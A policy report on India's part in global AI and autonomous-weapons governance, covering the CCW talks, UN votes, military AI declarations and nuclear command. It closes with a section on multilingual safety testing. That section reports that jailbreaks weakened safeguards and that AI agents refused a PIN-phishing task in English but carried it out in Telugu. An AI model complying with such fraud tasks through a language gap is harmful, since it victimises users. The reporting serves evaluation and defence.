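On 2 September 2025, India objected to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in that year's rolling text. Many governments hoped the phrase would settle how much human involvement an attack requires. The group had agreed on "human judgement" in 2019 and on "control" in 2023, according to India's statement, but had never linked the two. India thought combining them could create unclear obligations for designers and commanders. It also asked which features of a mission, target or weapon would define the "context".

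India said it was "not entirely opposed" to the phrase, provided everyone read it the same way. In India's reading, human decisions during design, programming and mission planning could be enough, without a human staying involved while the weapon operates.

In practice, an officer might order a drone to attack any tank in a certain valley during the next six hours. Under India's reading, the officer could satisfy the requirement before take-off. If the rules also required someone to review each target, a person would have to look at the tank before the drone fired, and might notice that its crew was surrendering. The United States and Russia removed a review requirement like this a year later.

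The final text is compatible with India's view. The American delegate described it as explaining the concepts of "control and human judgment", and Italy's delegate said that people could exercise them "directly or indirectly". But the United States and Russia had their own reasons to want flexible wording, and both had larger legal teams. India may have influenced this part of the text, but the evidence is not enough to distinguish its influence from theirs.

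### How India voted in the General Assembly

India's votes on autonomous weapons changed more than its arguments did. The General Assembly's First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament, voted on a resolution on these weapons in each of these three years.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Abstained |
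| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | For |

In 2023 governments used the resolution to ask the UN Secretary-General for a report on autonomous weapons. In 2024 they scheduled consultations in New York, open to countries outside the CCW. Both steps moved some of the discussion away from the CCW, the forum India preferred. In 2025 governments urged the CCW's parties to complete the expert group's set of elements.

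In its November 2025 explanation of vote, India thanked the sponsors for their efforts "to accommodate our concerns". It did not list those concerns, but it repeated that the CCW was the right place for the talks, and the 2025 resolution gave the CCW the central role. So the sponsors probably conceded more than India did. India still abstained on a preambular paragraph about human rights law, which it considered outside the committee's remit.

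The United States moved in the opposite direction, supporting the first two resolutions and opposing the third. India therefore did not simply follow Washington, whatever interests they shared in Geneva.

India's vote in 2025 was not a vote for a treaty. That September, 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate an instrument based on the rolling text. According to Varella's *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2025), they included Pakistan, France and Germany but not India.

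### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the expert group's text. On the first day, Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. In a video message, António Guterres asked the delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Deen (2026) in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*.

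Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol, JURIST reported. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. The talks ended in the early hours of 21 November with a compromise to continue drafting for two more years. The expert group is to recommend by the end of 2028 whether the result should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

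The parties reached a narrow compromise, agreeing to "elaborate" an instrument because some countries would not accept a mandate to "negotiate" one. The conference president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, explained this to AFP without naming the countries, according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026). He said the work should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows under regulation.

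At the preparatory meeting in September, India had called the draft text "a strong and carefully balanced foundation" and asked the parties to endorse it at the conference. It wanted the expert group to have enough time for further deliberations and to become a place where governments compare how they apply the agreed principles at home. It also warned against "parallel mandates" outside the CCW and asked the parties to decide the next steps by consensus.

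India got most of what it asked for. The work stays in the CCW, the group has two more years, and nobody has promised a treaty. The outcome goes beyond India's request in one respect, because the group now has to draft an instrument as well as deliberate. That gave the other side something in the compromise, though campaigners called it "watered-down" and the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

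Before the conference, Lex International, a Geneva organisation that funds policy work, had named India as a key opponent of negotiations, alongside the United States, Russia and Israel. The exam-coaching site Civilsdaily relays the claim in *128 countries agree text on lethal autonomous weapons*. The claim is consistent with India's requests in September, when it asked for more deliberation while others asked for a mandate to negotiate. But JURIST and AFP attributed the main resistance at the November conference to the United States and Russia, and neither reported an Indian objection. India had the power to block, the highest degree of voice on the five-level scale, but it could let others do the blocking and faced few of the diplomatic consequences.

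This position separated India from much of the Global South. Brazil led the push for a treaty, and South Africa told the September meeting that after a decade of talks the parties should issue a "clear negotiating mandate". South Africa also wanted the work to stay in the CCW, which shows that India could support negotiations without giving up its preferred forum. Campaigners counted 98 states as supporting binding rules or open to them, too many for most of them to be rich countries.

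### Declarations on responsible military AI

Armed forces also use AI to analyse intelligence, plan supplies and recommend targets, and the CCW covers little of this. The Netherlands and South Korea therefore started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first, in The Hague in February 2023, produced a call to action, and the second, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more detailed blueprint. India endorsed neither of these non-binding documents.

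The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023. Governments that endorse it promise to keep a responsible human chain of command, test their systems rigorously, and have senior officials approve the most consequential ones. IDSA counts 58 endorsers. India is not one of them, although the declaration is voluntary and close to what Indian diplomats recommend.

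On 15 June 2026 India's ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, told a UN meeting in Geneva that the growing number of parallel initiatives carried a "real risk of fragmentation" and competing rules, NDTV reported. He said smaller groups should "reinforce and enrich" established multilateral processes. That principle is fair, but a government can endorse a declaration and still work through the UN. India has signed texts on civilian AI from several selective groups. A more likely reason for its caution on military AI is that even a voluntary promise can limit what a government later feels able to do with its weapons.

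Staying out also reduced India's influence over texts that other armies now use as a reference. The loss has shrunk because support for the REAIM summits has weakened. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only about a third of the 85 governments present endorsed the final document, and the United States and China did not.

### UN resolutions on military AI

India has been more willing to take part when the UN is the host. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/239, its first on military AI. In it, the Assembly affirmed that international law applies at every stage of a military AI system's life, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. According to NDTV, India was among 30 countries that contributed to the resulting report.

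India also co-sponsored the June 2026 meeting alongside the Netherlands and South Korea, which organised it with the UN's disarmament office. Those two countries started the REAIM summits, so India seems to object more to the REAIM grouping than to the countries that founded it. Singh told the meeting that responsibility for decisions on the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", and that human judgement must remain "throughout the AI lifecycle".

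These statements sound stricter than India's amendments in the CCW, but the two are compatible, because a government can hold a commander responsible for an attack without requiring anyone to check the target. Holding commanders responsible afterwards may deter recklessness, but it does not help people the weapon has already hit by mistake.

Singh spent much of the speech arguing that rules for military AI should not entrench the technological divide and that developing countries should share in the benefits. India makes the same argument about access to frontier models, but it is harder to apply to weapons. Unlike the spread of medical AI, which helps patients, the spread of autonomous weapons could arm more sides in more wars. Singh himself said that nearly every government had warned of advanced military AI reaching non-state groups.

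### AI and nuclear weapons

In late 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of using AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons, despite American and Russian opposition. India, which has nuclear weapons, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 24 February 2026 that AI in nuclear command "raises questions" and that the decision to use nuclear weapons "would be taken by humans". The speaker was India's foreign secretary, Misri, according to the Tribune's *Preserving strategic stability remains vital* (2026).

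It is good that a nuclear power has said this publicly, but the commitment covers only the final decision. An AI system could still mistakenly detect incoming missiles in radar data and recommend a response. A leader with six minutes to decide might have no way to check the recommendation, and could keep the commitment while acting on the system's mistake.

Two of India's other nuclear policies reduce this danger. India promises not to use nuclear weapons first, so it has less reason to act on a warning alone. It has also asked nuclear powers to take their weapons off "hair-trigger alert", which would give people more time to discover a false alarm. Misri repeated both positions in the same speech but did not apply them to AI. India could do so on its own. For instance, it could promise never to launch in response to an AI warning that people had not confirmed by other means.

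The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A similar statement by India and Pakistan would be more useful than India's statement alone, because missiles would take only minutes to fly between them.

### India's framework for trustworthy AI in defence

India's main domestic text on military AI is the Evaluating Trustworthy AI (ETAI) framework, from the state-run Defence Research and Development Organisation. It has five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. IDSA describes it as a risk-based model for assessing defence AI during research and development. India presented it at an event in Geneva on the day of Singh's speech, and Singh suggested it could inform international rules.

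The framework strengthens India's claim to a say on military AI because its diplomats can present a method that Indian engineers are supposed to use. The framework's first principle is also close to the requirement for "reliable" operation that the United States and Russia struck out of the CCW text. In 2027, India could propose restoring that requirement and cite the framework in support.

None of the five principles concerns human control, however. An autonomous weapon could be reliable, secure, transparent, fair and private, and still choose whom to kill without human approval. The framework is useful for deciding whether a system works as its designers intended, but the main dispute in Geneva is over which decisions a person must make, and the framework does not address that.

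### India's reasons and the case for binding rules

India's strongest reason for caution is that it has disputed borders with Pakistan and China, both of which have nuclear weapons. IDSA points to China's work on "intelligentised" warfare, which brings autonomy into many weapon systems, and argues that India cannot accept rules that would favour a more advanced rival. India and Pakistan both used drones extensively during four days of fighting in May 2025. The Indian government has funded military AI for years, and in 2022 it displayed 75 AI products for defence. A ban might therefore affect weapons that India is already developing.

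India has long avoided arms agreements that it thinks would disadvantage it. It stayed out of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty for this reason, and in 2025 it abstained on resolutions supporting the mine ban and the Arms Trade Treaty. In November 2026, only India and Israel voted against a resolution on regional arms control proposed by Pakistan and Belarus (The New Indian Express, *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control*, 2026). 180 countries voted for it, so India is prepared to be isolated when it sees a threat to its security.

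Inequality is a weaker objection to a CCW protocol, which would set the same limits for every country that accepted it. India could also negotiate a protocol and then decline to join. The greater risk for India is that it would follow the rules while a rival cheated. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot easily tell whether a drone's software waits for an operator's approval, and an army could change the software after they left. India has accepted the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons, perhaps, IDSA suggests, because they apply universally and provide for verification. But the biological treaty has no inspection system, and neither does the protocol on blinding lasers, so India has accepted binding limits before without being able to check that everyone obeyed them.

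The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from the third day of the conference, urged governments to act now. The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and to restrict the rest. Its main reason is that the law of war requires judgements about particular people in particular circumstances. A commander who approved a type of target hours earlier could not have known that a soldier would be surrendering, or that a farmer would be carrying a tool that looks like a rifle.

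India replies that autonomous weapons may be more accurate than frightened or exhausted soldiers. This could be true for some tasks, such as intercepting missiles or attacking ships far from civilians. But it is a reason to require proof of reliability, and governments deleted the words "predictable" and "reliable" from the text that India praised. Until armies publish test results, other governments have little reason to trust the promised accuracy.

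Indian officials less often discuss the security argument for rules. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. It carried no warhead and killed nobody, and Pakistan did not retaliate. If an autonomous drone crossed the border and destroyed a Pakistani radar station by mistake, Pakistani officers would have to decide quickly whether the strike was deliberate. The two countries already notify each other before testing ballistic missiles. They could also agree to report any autonomous weapon that crosses the border or escapes its operators' control, without either having to give up a weapon.

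On balance, India's circumstances justify refusing a total ban, but not resisting every binding rule. Its record on landmines suggests a middle course. India rejects the ban on mines because it wants them for its long borders, yet it accepted the CCW protocol that regulates them. Under that protocol it has stopped producing mines that detectors cannot find. A similar protocol could limit where, for how long and against what an autonomous weapon may operate, and require that a person be able to stop it. In its March 2025 amendments, India accepted limits of this kind as options, so the remaining disagreement is largely over whether to make them compulsory.

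India also has a practical reason to compromise before 2028. In den Bosch warned in March 2026 that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the CCW failed, as Le Poidevin reported for Reuters. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions took that route in 1997 and 2008, and India joined neither treaty. Countries seeking a breakaway treaty on autonomous weapons would have plenty of governments to approach, since 163 states supported an Assembly resolution on the subject in 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Many of those states may not want a treaty, as India's own vote for the 2025 resolution shows. But if enough of them wrote one outside the CCW, India could no longer use its veto in Geneva to control the text.

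## Why India's voice is limited

India can block a decision in the CCW, but it has no part in the US-China talks. The table covers nineteen cases and separates the limits on India's voice that others imposed from those India chose. Where India could already shape the agenda or block a decision, the last column gives the main reason it did not do more to support guardrails.

| Forum | India's degree of voice | Exclusion or choice |
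|---|---|---|
| CCW talks on autonomous weapons | Power to block | Choice: India preferred a non-binding result |
| G20 declaration, 2023 | Power to block, influence on the agenda | Choice: India put digital infrastructure first |
| BRICS declaration, 2026 | Power to block, influence on the agenda and probably the text | Choice: no proposal to restrain frontier models |
| New Delhi summit, 2026 | Influence on the agenda and probably the text | Choice: India left out severe risks |
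| Global Partnership on AI | Influence on the agenda and probably the text | Choice: India put access first |
| Paris summit, 2025 | Influence on the agenda | Choice, shared with France |
| Bletchley Declaration and Seoul ministers' statement | A seat | Unclear |
| UN Global Dialogue, 2026 | A seat | Choice: no reported proposal on limits |
| Pax Silica | A seat, but none in US decisions on access to models | Exclusion |
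| REAIM summits and US declaration on military AI | No known influence on the texts | Choice: India did not endorse them |
| OECD council | No seat | Choice: India had not applied by 2024 |
| WAICO | No seat | Choice |
| Network of AI safety institutes | No seat as of July 2026 | Unclear: India had no institute ready at the start |
| Council of Europe AI treaty | No seat | Unclear |
| Smaller sessions at Bletchley and Seoul | No seat | Probably exclusion |
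| G7 Hiroshima process | No seat | Exclusion |
| UN Security Council | No seat in 2026 | Exclusion |
| US-China talks | No seat | Exclusion |
| White House accord | No seat | Exclusion |

India's own choices were the main limit on its voice in ten cases, and exclusion was the main limit in six. The main limit is unclear in the other three. But India was excluded from the forums whose members have the most control over frontier models.

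### No frontier developer of its own

If India's voice were limited mainly because it has no frontier AI developer, other countries without one would also be missing from talks about frontier models. The US-China talks and the White House accord fit this explanation, because India had no company of its own to make promises about. According to *India AI Mission* (2026), a budget analysis by the Bengaluru think tank Takshashila Institution, the most advanced reasoning models are in American and Chinese laboratories.

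Having an AI developer like Google DeepMind or Mistral would not have been enough to bring India into the US-China talks. DeepMind is based in London and Mistral in Paris, yet neither Britain nor France joined those talks. Other forums have included governments without such a developer. Most governments in the Bletchley testing session had none, and neither Singapore nor Kenya had one when they joined the network of safety institutes.

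India is unlikely to gain entry to the narrowest talks this way soon. *India's AI Gambit* (Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty, 2026) estimates that about $20 billion could be available for AI in India over five years, against $350 billion in China and roughly $1 trillion in the United States. These estimates are loose, and more than half of India's total is a fund that also covers quantum computing and other technologies, but the gap is still too large for better diplomacy to close.

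### Club rules that predate AI

The G7 settled its membership in the 1970s, and the Security Council's five permanent members have held their seats since 1945. If these old membership decisions explain India's limited voice, India should be absent from AI talks inside these bodies whatever its AI policy. It is absent from the Hiroshima process and, in 2026, from the Security Council. The same explanation probably applies to the smaller sessions at Bletchley and Seoul, which the hosts built around the G7.

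But those hosts also invited Australia, South Korea and Singapore, which are not G7 members. The Council of Europe let eleven non-members help negotiate its AI treaty, and Indonesia and Thailand have begun the process of joining the OECD. Old membership rules therefore explain fewer of India's absences than they appear to.

Some old rules also help India. The parties to the CCW were making decisions by consensus long before anyone proposed a rule on autonomous weapons, and that practice gives India a veto.

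Xavier thinks India's traditional complaint about closed forums is out of date, because on subjects such as data flows and chip supply chains "there are no rooms to join". At least one forum now exists for frontier models, but the United States and China have not invited anyone else to join it.

### India's refusal to be bound

A government that dislikes binding commitments is likely to sign voluntary texts and resist treaties. India's record in the CCW fits this pattern, since it has asked for a political instrument instead of a binding protocol. Its absence from the OECD is weaker evidence, because India has never said that the reviews required for membership kept it out.

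The AI summits fit this pattern too, although they don't show that India's voice suffered. Before the New Delhi summit, Ajey Lele predicted in The Wire that India would seek a broad, non-binding declaration and judge it more by the number of participants than by its legal force. He was right, and most other governments wanted the same.

India has been reluctant to make even non-binding promises on military AI, such as those in the REAIM documents and the American declaration. But it accepted the binding treaty on chemical weapons, so it seems to object most to limits it considers unequal or hard to verify.

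A refusal to accept legal duties can't explain India's absence from the network of AI safety institutes, because members take on none. It is also a poor explanation for India's absence from WAICO. India's distrust of China, which is not among the six explanations, is a better one.

The United States rejects global governance of AI more bluntly than India does, yet it still has more influence than any other country. A country can refuse commitments and keep its influence if others need its companies or chips. India has less to offer, so it loses more influence by refusing.

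### Access before severe risk

This explanation fits more cases than any other. If it is right, India will promote access and development whenever it controls an agenda. It did so at the G20, in the Global Partnership on AI, at the Paris and New Delhi summits, and in BRICS. Its speech at the UN Dialogue followed the same pattern.

Waslekar and colleagues found the same priority in India's domestic policy. They write that Indian policy documents rarely focus on loss of human control, and that the official risk assessment tool covers practical problems such as biased data, security and financial losses. They also found no public institution dedicated to forecasting AI risks. Some leading researchers share the government's priorities. Mitesh Khapra, who heads the language technology group AI4Bharat, told Waslekar's team that "sometimes we over-worry" about bias and cultural threats, and wanted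 India to begin with uses where bias matters less.

India's preference for light regulation only partly sets it apart. Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance, 2025* (2026) compared the United States, the European Union, China and India, and found that all four were leaning towards a lighter touch. Developing countries can still address severe risks. According to Waslekar and colleagues, Brazil's AI bills rank existential risks alongside everyday ones, and a South African policy document also covers them.

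India's own record has exceptions. It signed the Seoul ministers' statement on biological weapons and loss of control, and its 2025 guidelines mention loss of control. Some former officials also want a tougher approach. Pankaj Saran, a former ambassador who convenes the think tank NatStrat, wrote in the foreword to *India's AI Gambit* that India could "legitimately demand responsible behaviour" because it supplies AI companies with customers, talent and data. He also suggested reports on what advanced models, including imported ones, would mean for national security. If the government took this advice, it would have something specific to propose abroad.

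### Few specialist officials and a small safety institute

A shortage of specialists should hurt India more when negotiators need technical proposals than when they need good organisation, and the record broadly fits this. India had enough organisers to run seven working groups for its summit and more than 400 BRICS meetings. But it had no tested benchmark to offer the network of safety institutes, and its reported remarks at the UN Dialogue included no plan for testing or incident reporting.

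India's AI safety effort has a small budget. In December 2024 the government gave Parliament a breakdown of the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget of 10,372 crore rupees (a crore is ten million). Computing power received over 40%, as the Takshashila Institution also reports. The "Safe and Trusted AI" programme, which includes the safety institute, received 20.46 crore rupees (a little over $2 million), or 0.2% of the total.

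Nobody outside the government seems to know how much of this has gone to the institute or how many people work there. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) announced a central hub whose partner universities and companies would take on projects. In ThePrint's *Budget 2026 allocates Rs 1,000 crore for IndiaAI Mission* (2026), Raman Jit Singh Chima of Access Now, a digital rights group, said that the government had since described it as a virtual institute and that spending on it was unclear.

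India's AI safety institute is small mainly because the government ranked other things higher, not because money was short. The IndiaAI Mission had a budget of 2,000 crore rupees for the year to March 2026 but was expected to spend only about 800 crore. A tenth of the difference would have been nearly six times the safety programme's allocation for all five years. The institute's small size limits India's voice, but that limit is partly a result of India's own priorities.

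India's diplomats are also stretched. A parliamentary committee counted 1,011 officers in the Indian Foreign Service in 2023. Of these, 334 worked at headquarters across 57 divisions, about six per division. The officers who cover new and strategic technologies, including AI, must also follow telecoms and other subjects. At the CCW talks in September 2026, the United States and Russia each brought about ten legal experts for a single text.

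Waslekar and colleagues add that concentrating AI policy in the IT ministry (MeitY) could leave India reacting to other countries' proposals. They recommend a national council under the prime minister that would include the security services and scientific agencies. The governance group set up in April 2026 brings in other ministries, but the IT minister reportedly chairs it.

### Dependence on American technology

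India's dependence on the United States may limit its voice by discouraging it from opposing Washington, especially after it lost access to American models. Consistent with this, India asked for reliable access in June 2026 but did not publicly ask for a say in the rules. The American preference for light regulation may also have influenced the New Delhi declaration, though the evidence for that is weak.

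In other cases, India has acted more independently of the United States. It supported the 2025 UN resolution on autonomous weapons, which the United States opposed. It also did not join the United States and Paraguay, the only countries to vote against the members of the UN's scientific panel.

Indian companies have also been willing to use Chinese technology. In November 2026 Sarvam, which has received subsidised chips from the government, announced a service for running open-weight models, several of them Chinese. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, report that people immediately questioned whether a state-backed company should build a business on foreign models, and blame government policy for supporting a few chosen firms instead of a wider industry. Sarvam's decision was commercial, not diplomatic, but it shows that India does not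 depend entirely on the United States.

India's dependence on foreign AI models may affect what it says to Washington, but it can't explain why India has less voice in the international network of AI safety institutes than Singapore and Kenya. Both are smaller countries that depend just as much on foreign models, and both are members of the network.

### What Britain, the EU, Singapore and Kenya did

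Britain spent money early and hired people who could test models. In 2023 it gave £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI safety institute, around fifty times what India set aside for its whole safety programme. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. According to All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, company heads, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, agreed to provide access to frontier models before release. In return, developers got expert testing. Britain later began coordinating the international network.

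Britain had other advantages that India could not copy, such as a frontier laboratory in London, a G7 seat and close intelligence ties with Washington. Britain's institute did not protect British users from the American ban in June 2026, but it did give Britain influence over how others test models, the area where India is weakest.

The EU relied on its market, since any company that wants European customers must follow its AI Act. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, governments and the European Parliament adopted it in 2024, and the Commission's AI Office grew to more than 125 staff. Lele points out that companies still have considerable influence, because a voluntary code of practice leaves them room to decide how to comply. But they have to use that influence within a process the EU runs.

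India has a large market, as the EU does, but it has not passed a law for frontier models. It might have to accept weaker terms than the EU because many of its users pay little or nothing, so a developer could more easily afford to leave.

Singapore's example would be easier for India to follow. Singapore gave the work of a safety institute to an existing research body, the Digital Trust Centre, which All Tech Is Human counts among bodies that do similar work under other names. Singapore had founded the centre in 2022 with S$50 million, so the centre already had researchers when the network began. India could do something similar with the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, which already studies safety and ethics. The centre would need a public mandate, a stable budget and people who can test for severe risks as well as bias.

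Kenya had nothing comparable to Britain's institute, so joining the network did not require a large testing budget. But Kenya has had a special envoy on technology, Philip Thigo, since 2023, which gave other governments an obvious person to deal with. It also had unusually good relations with the United States, which named it a major non-NATO ally a few months before the network's first meeting. The founders may also have wanted an African member. These advantages make Kenya's case a less certain guide for India than Singapore's.

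Indian experts in a discussion summarised in Mondaq's *India's AI Safety Institute* called joining the network essential for sharing standards and warned that India would lose opportunities to shape them if it delayed.

### The nuclear precedent

India has been outside an international technology regime before. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, recognised as nuclear powers only the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member had to give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections, while the five promised only to negotiate disarmament in good faith. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964, so the cut-off date favoured India's rival.

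Indian diplomats called the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty unequal. They objected that it let the five recognised nuclear-weapon states build more weapons, required inspections only of the others, and restricted nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation. When the United States offered to supply such explosions commercially, India called the idea "atomic apartheid". The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to four, with India among the 21 countries that abstained.

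The archives show a less idealistic side to India's refusal to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). According to IDSA's *NPT@50*, the government had decided to refuse, partly to keep open the option of building a bomb, before the United States and the Soviet Union presented their joint draft. In April 1968, M. A. Husain, India's representative at the talks, advised colleagues not to propose amendments because that might imply India would sign. A committee of senior officials recommended voting for stronger disarmament clauses and then saying they did not go far enough. India thus deliberately gave up influence on the text to protect its freedom to stay out of the treaty.

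In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert and called the explosion peaceful. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian research. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, and the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) to coordinate export controls. In 1978 the United States passed a law that barred reactor fuel exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. The law affected India's power station at Tarapur, which used American fuel.

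India tested five more devices in May 1998 and declared itself a nuclear power. Pakistan tested its own weapons later that month. The United States, Japan and others imposed sanctions, and the Security Council condemned both countries. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2001, partly because it wanted better relations with India.

In July 2005, India and the United States announced a deal under which India would separate its civilian reactors from its weapons programme, open the civilian ones to inspection and continue its pause on nuclear testing. India would also follow the export guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and the Missile Technology Control Regime. In September 2008, the NSG's 45 members agreed to exempt India from the rule that buyers must accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities, even though India kept its weapons and had never signed the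 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules let India buy reactors and uranium but did not give India a vote in the group. India applied to join in 2016, but China opposed the application, and the group decides by consensus. An exemption from other countries' rules can therefore benefit India without giving it a say in their later decisions.

### How Indians apply it to AI

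At the New Delhi summit, Prime Minister Narendra Modi compared AI to nuclear power and said people could use either for destruction or for good (Oman Observer, *At AI Summit, India tries to find a way*).

Raja Mohan (2026) argues in *Bhabha, Cold War, nuclear technology, 1955* that India should build its own capacity, work closely with the United States and other advanced economies, and bring practical experience to global negotiations. His model is Homi Bhabha, the physicist who founded India's nuclear programme and presided over a UN conference on peaceful atomic energy in 1955. Bhabha argued for developing countries' access to nuclear technology while building reactors at home with foreign help. Raja Mohan thinks India later misread nuclear politics and was isolated by the mid-1970s. Its programme stagnated, while China and South Korea, which started later, became exporters.

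Another Indian proposal would restrain the leaders in AI and leave latecomers free to catch up, the opposite of what the NPT did. Founding Fuel's *India's AI Gambit*, a separate essay with the same title as the Waslekar report, calls for a treaty limiting the computing used to train any model to 10^28 operations. That is a thousand times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 100,000 times what Indian language models used when the essay appeared. The cap would last ten years, with reviews every five. The United States and China would have little reason to accept it unless they also feared what larger models could do.

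The analogy is useful on one point, that rules which look weak at first can tighten later. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* recounts that the early NPT lacked universal membership and effective verification. Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. India would be unwise to assume that voluntary AI rules will stay voluntary.

India's position on AI is only partly comparable to its earlier position on nuclear weapons. In 1974 India had reactors, trained physicists and its own plutonium, so it could test a nuclear device without permission. It has no AI model that would give it similar bargaining power. India also knew the terms of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and could vote on them, whereas the United States and China have not published which AI incidents they will report.

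India would be harder to cut off completely from AI than from nuclear technology, because governments can count fuel rods, but anyone can copy an open-weight model in hours. However, access to a model on a foreign company's servers can end overnight, as it did with Fable 5, while a reactor keeps running until its fuel is used up. India waited 34 years after its first nuclear test for an exemption. If AI keeps advancing at its present pace, even a three-year wait could leave India several generations of models behind.

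### Ranking the explanations

The ranking gives each case to the explanation that fits it best, even where others contributed.

| Explanation | Cases it fits best | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Access before severe risk | G20, Global Partnership on AI, Paris, New Delhi, UN Dialogue, BRICS | 6 |
| Refusal to be bound | CCW, REAIM and the US military declaration, OECD | 3 |
| Club rules that predate AI | G7, Security Council, smaller sessions at Bletchley and Seoul | 3 |
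| No frontier developer | US-China talks, White House accord | 2 |
| Few specialists and a small institute | Network of safety institutes | 1 |
| Dependence on American technology | US decisions on access, despite a seat in Pax Silica | 1 |
| None of the six | Bletchley Declaration and Seoul ministers' statement, Council of Europe treaty, WAICO | 3 |

India's priorities explain more of its limited voice than any other factor does, and this finding is fairly firm. It would still hold without the Paris summit, where France shared responsibility for the agenda, and the UN Dialogue, which had little power whatever India said.

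The order below that is much less certain. If India avoided WAICO to protect its freedom of action, its refusal to be bound would rank above club rules. The shortage of specialists also deserves more weight than one case suggests, because it probably weakened India's contribution in Paris and at the UN.

Counting cases gives a non-binding declaration the same weight as the US-China talks. As a reason for India's absence where governments and companies have the most control over frontier models, the lack of a frontier developer should rank much higher, though having one would not guarantee India's inclusion.

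The reasons behind India's choices are also partly hidden. In 1968 its diplomats spoke publicly about fairness while officials privately protected the option of building a nuclear bomb, and historians could show this only with the government's papers. The papers on WAICO and the safety institutes' network are still closed and could change how those two cases are classified.

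## What India's absence costs global rules

Studies show that AI safeguards often work less well in Indian languages than in English, and India is not a member of the network of institutes that runs the main joint tests. This is the best-supported drawback of its absence, though nobody has measured how much Indian membership would help. The published rules also do not guarantee that India would be warned if a foreign company's AI agent entered its systems. Other possible effects, such as uncounted data centres and a refusal to obey rules that others wrote, are mostly conjecture.

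### A hundred million weekly users

OpenAI (2026) reported in February that more than 100 million people in India used ChatGPT every week. That is more people than live in any EU country. These users made up about an eighth of the worldwide total, according to TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market* (2026). Only the United States had more users. The figure includes free accounts, and students drove much of the growth.

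Developers test and release the models Indians use under rules made abroad, but India's large number of users does not by itself weaken a safeguard. A filter that stops a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent protects people in India and France equally, whoever wrote the rule behind it. India's absence does harm when a safeguard that works in France fails in India, most likely because of language.

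### Safeguards in Hindi, Telugu and other Indian languages

The network of safety institutes has tested models in two Indian languages without India's participation. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists the governments that took part in a ten-language test led by Singapore, and India is not among them. Canada's institute handled the Telugu testing.

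That test covered two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that results in other languages stayed within about 10–15% of the English ones. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions.

The Telugu results are less reassuring than that range suggests, partly because only one native speaker judged them. One model answered more than three-quarters of the Telugu prompts in English, and some Telugu answers were so garbled that they counted as harmless. A model can therefore look safe in Telugu because it writes the language badly, and it will lose that protection as its Telugu improves.

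The network's next exercise tested AI agents, which can use tools such as email and payment software. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how two models handled tasks involving fraud or private information, with 156 tasks in each language. An agent passed if it refused a harmful task or handled a harmless one without causing harm. Singapore's institute ran the Hindi tests, which the agents passed about 37% of the time, three percentage points less than in English. With so few tasks and only one run, a gap that small could be due to chance.

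The larger model's pass rate was about 25 points lower in Telugu than in English, and the smaller model's was about 10 points lower. Technical failures caused only part of the drop. One prompt asked the agents to pose as a phone company's customer service and get a customer to change a payment PIN through a fake link. Both agents refused in English but complied in Telugu.

Automated checking was also unreliable. In Telugu, the models acting as judges disagreed with human reviewers in 35–40% of cases, which usually means a tester needs more people who read the language.

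*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), a study from outside the network, covered more languages. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri wrote 500 prompts, a quarter of them harmless, on subjects such as caste, religion and health, and native speakers translated these into twelve South Asian languages. Ten models answered the prompts. Another model classified the answers as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or refused, and rated 18.7% of them unsafe.

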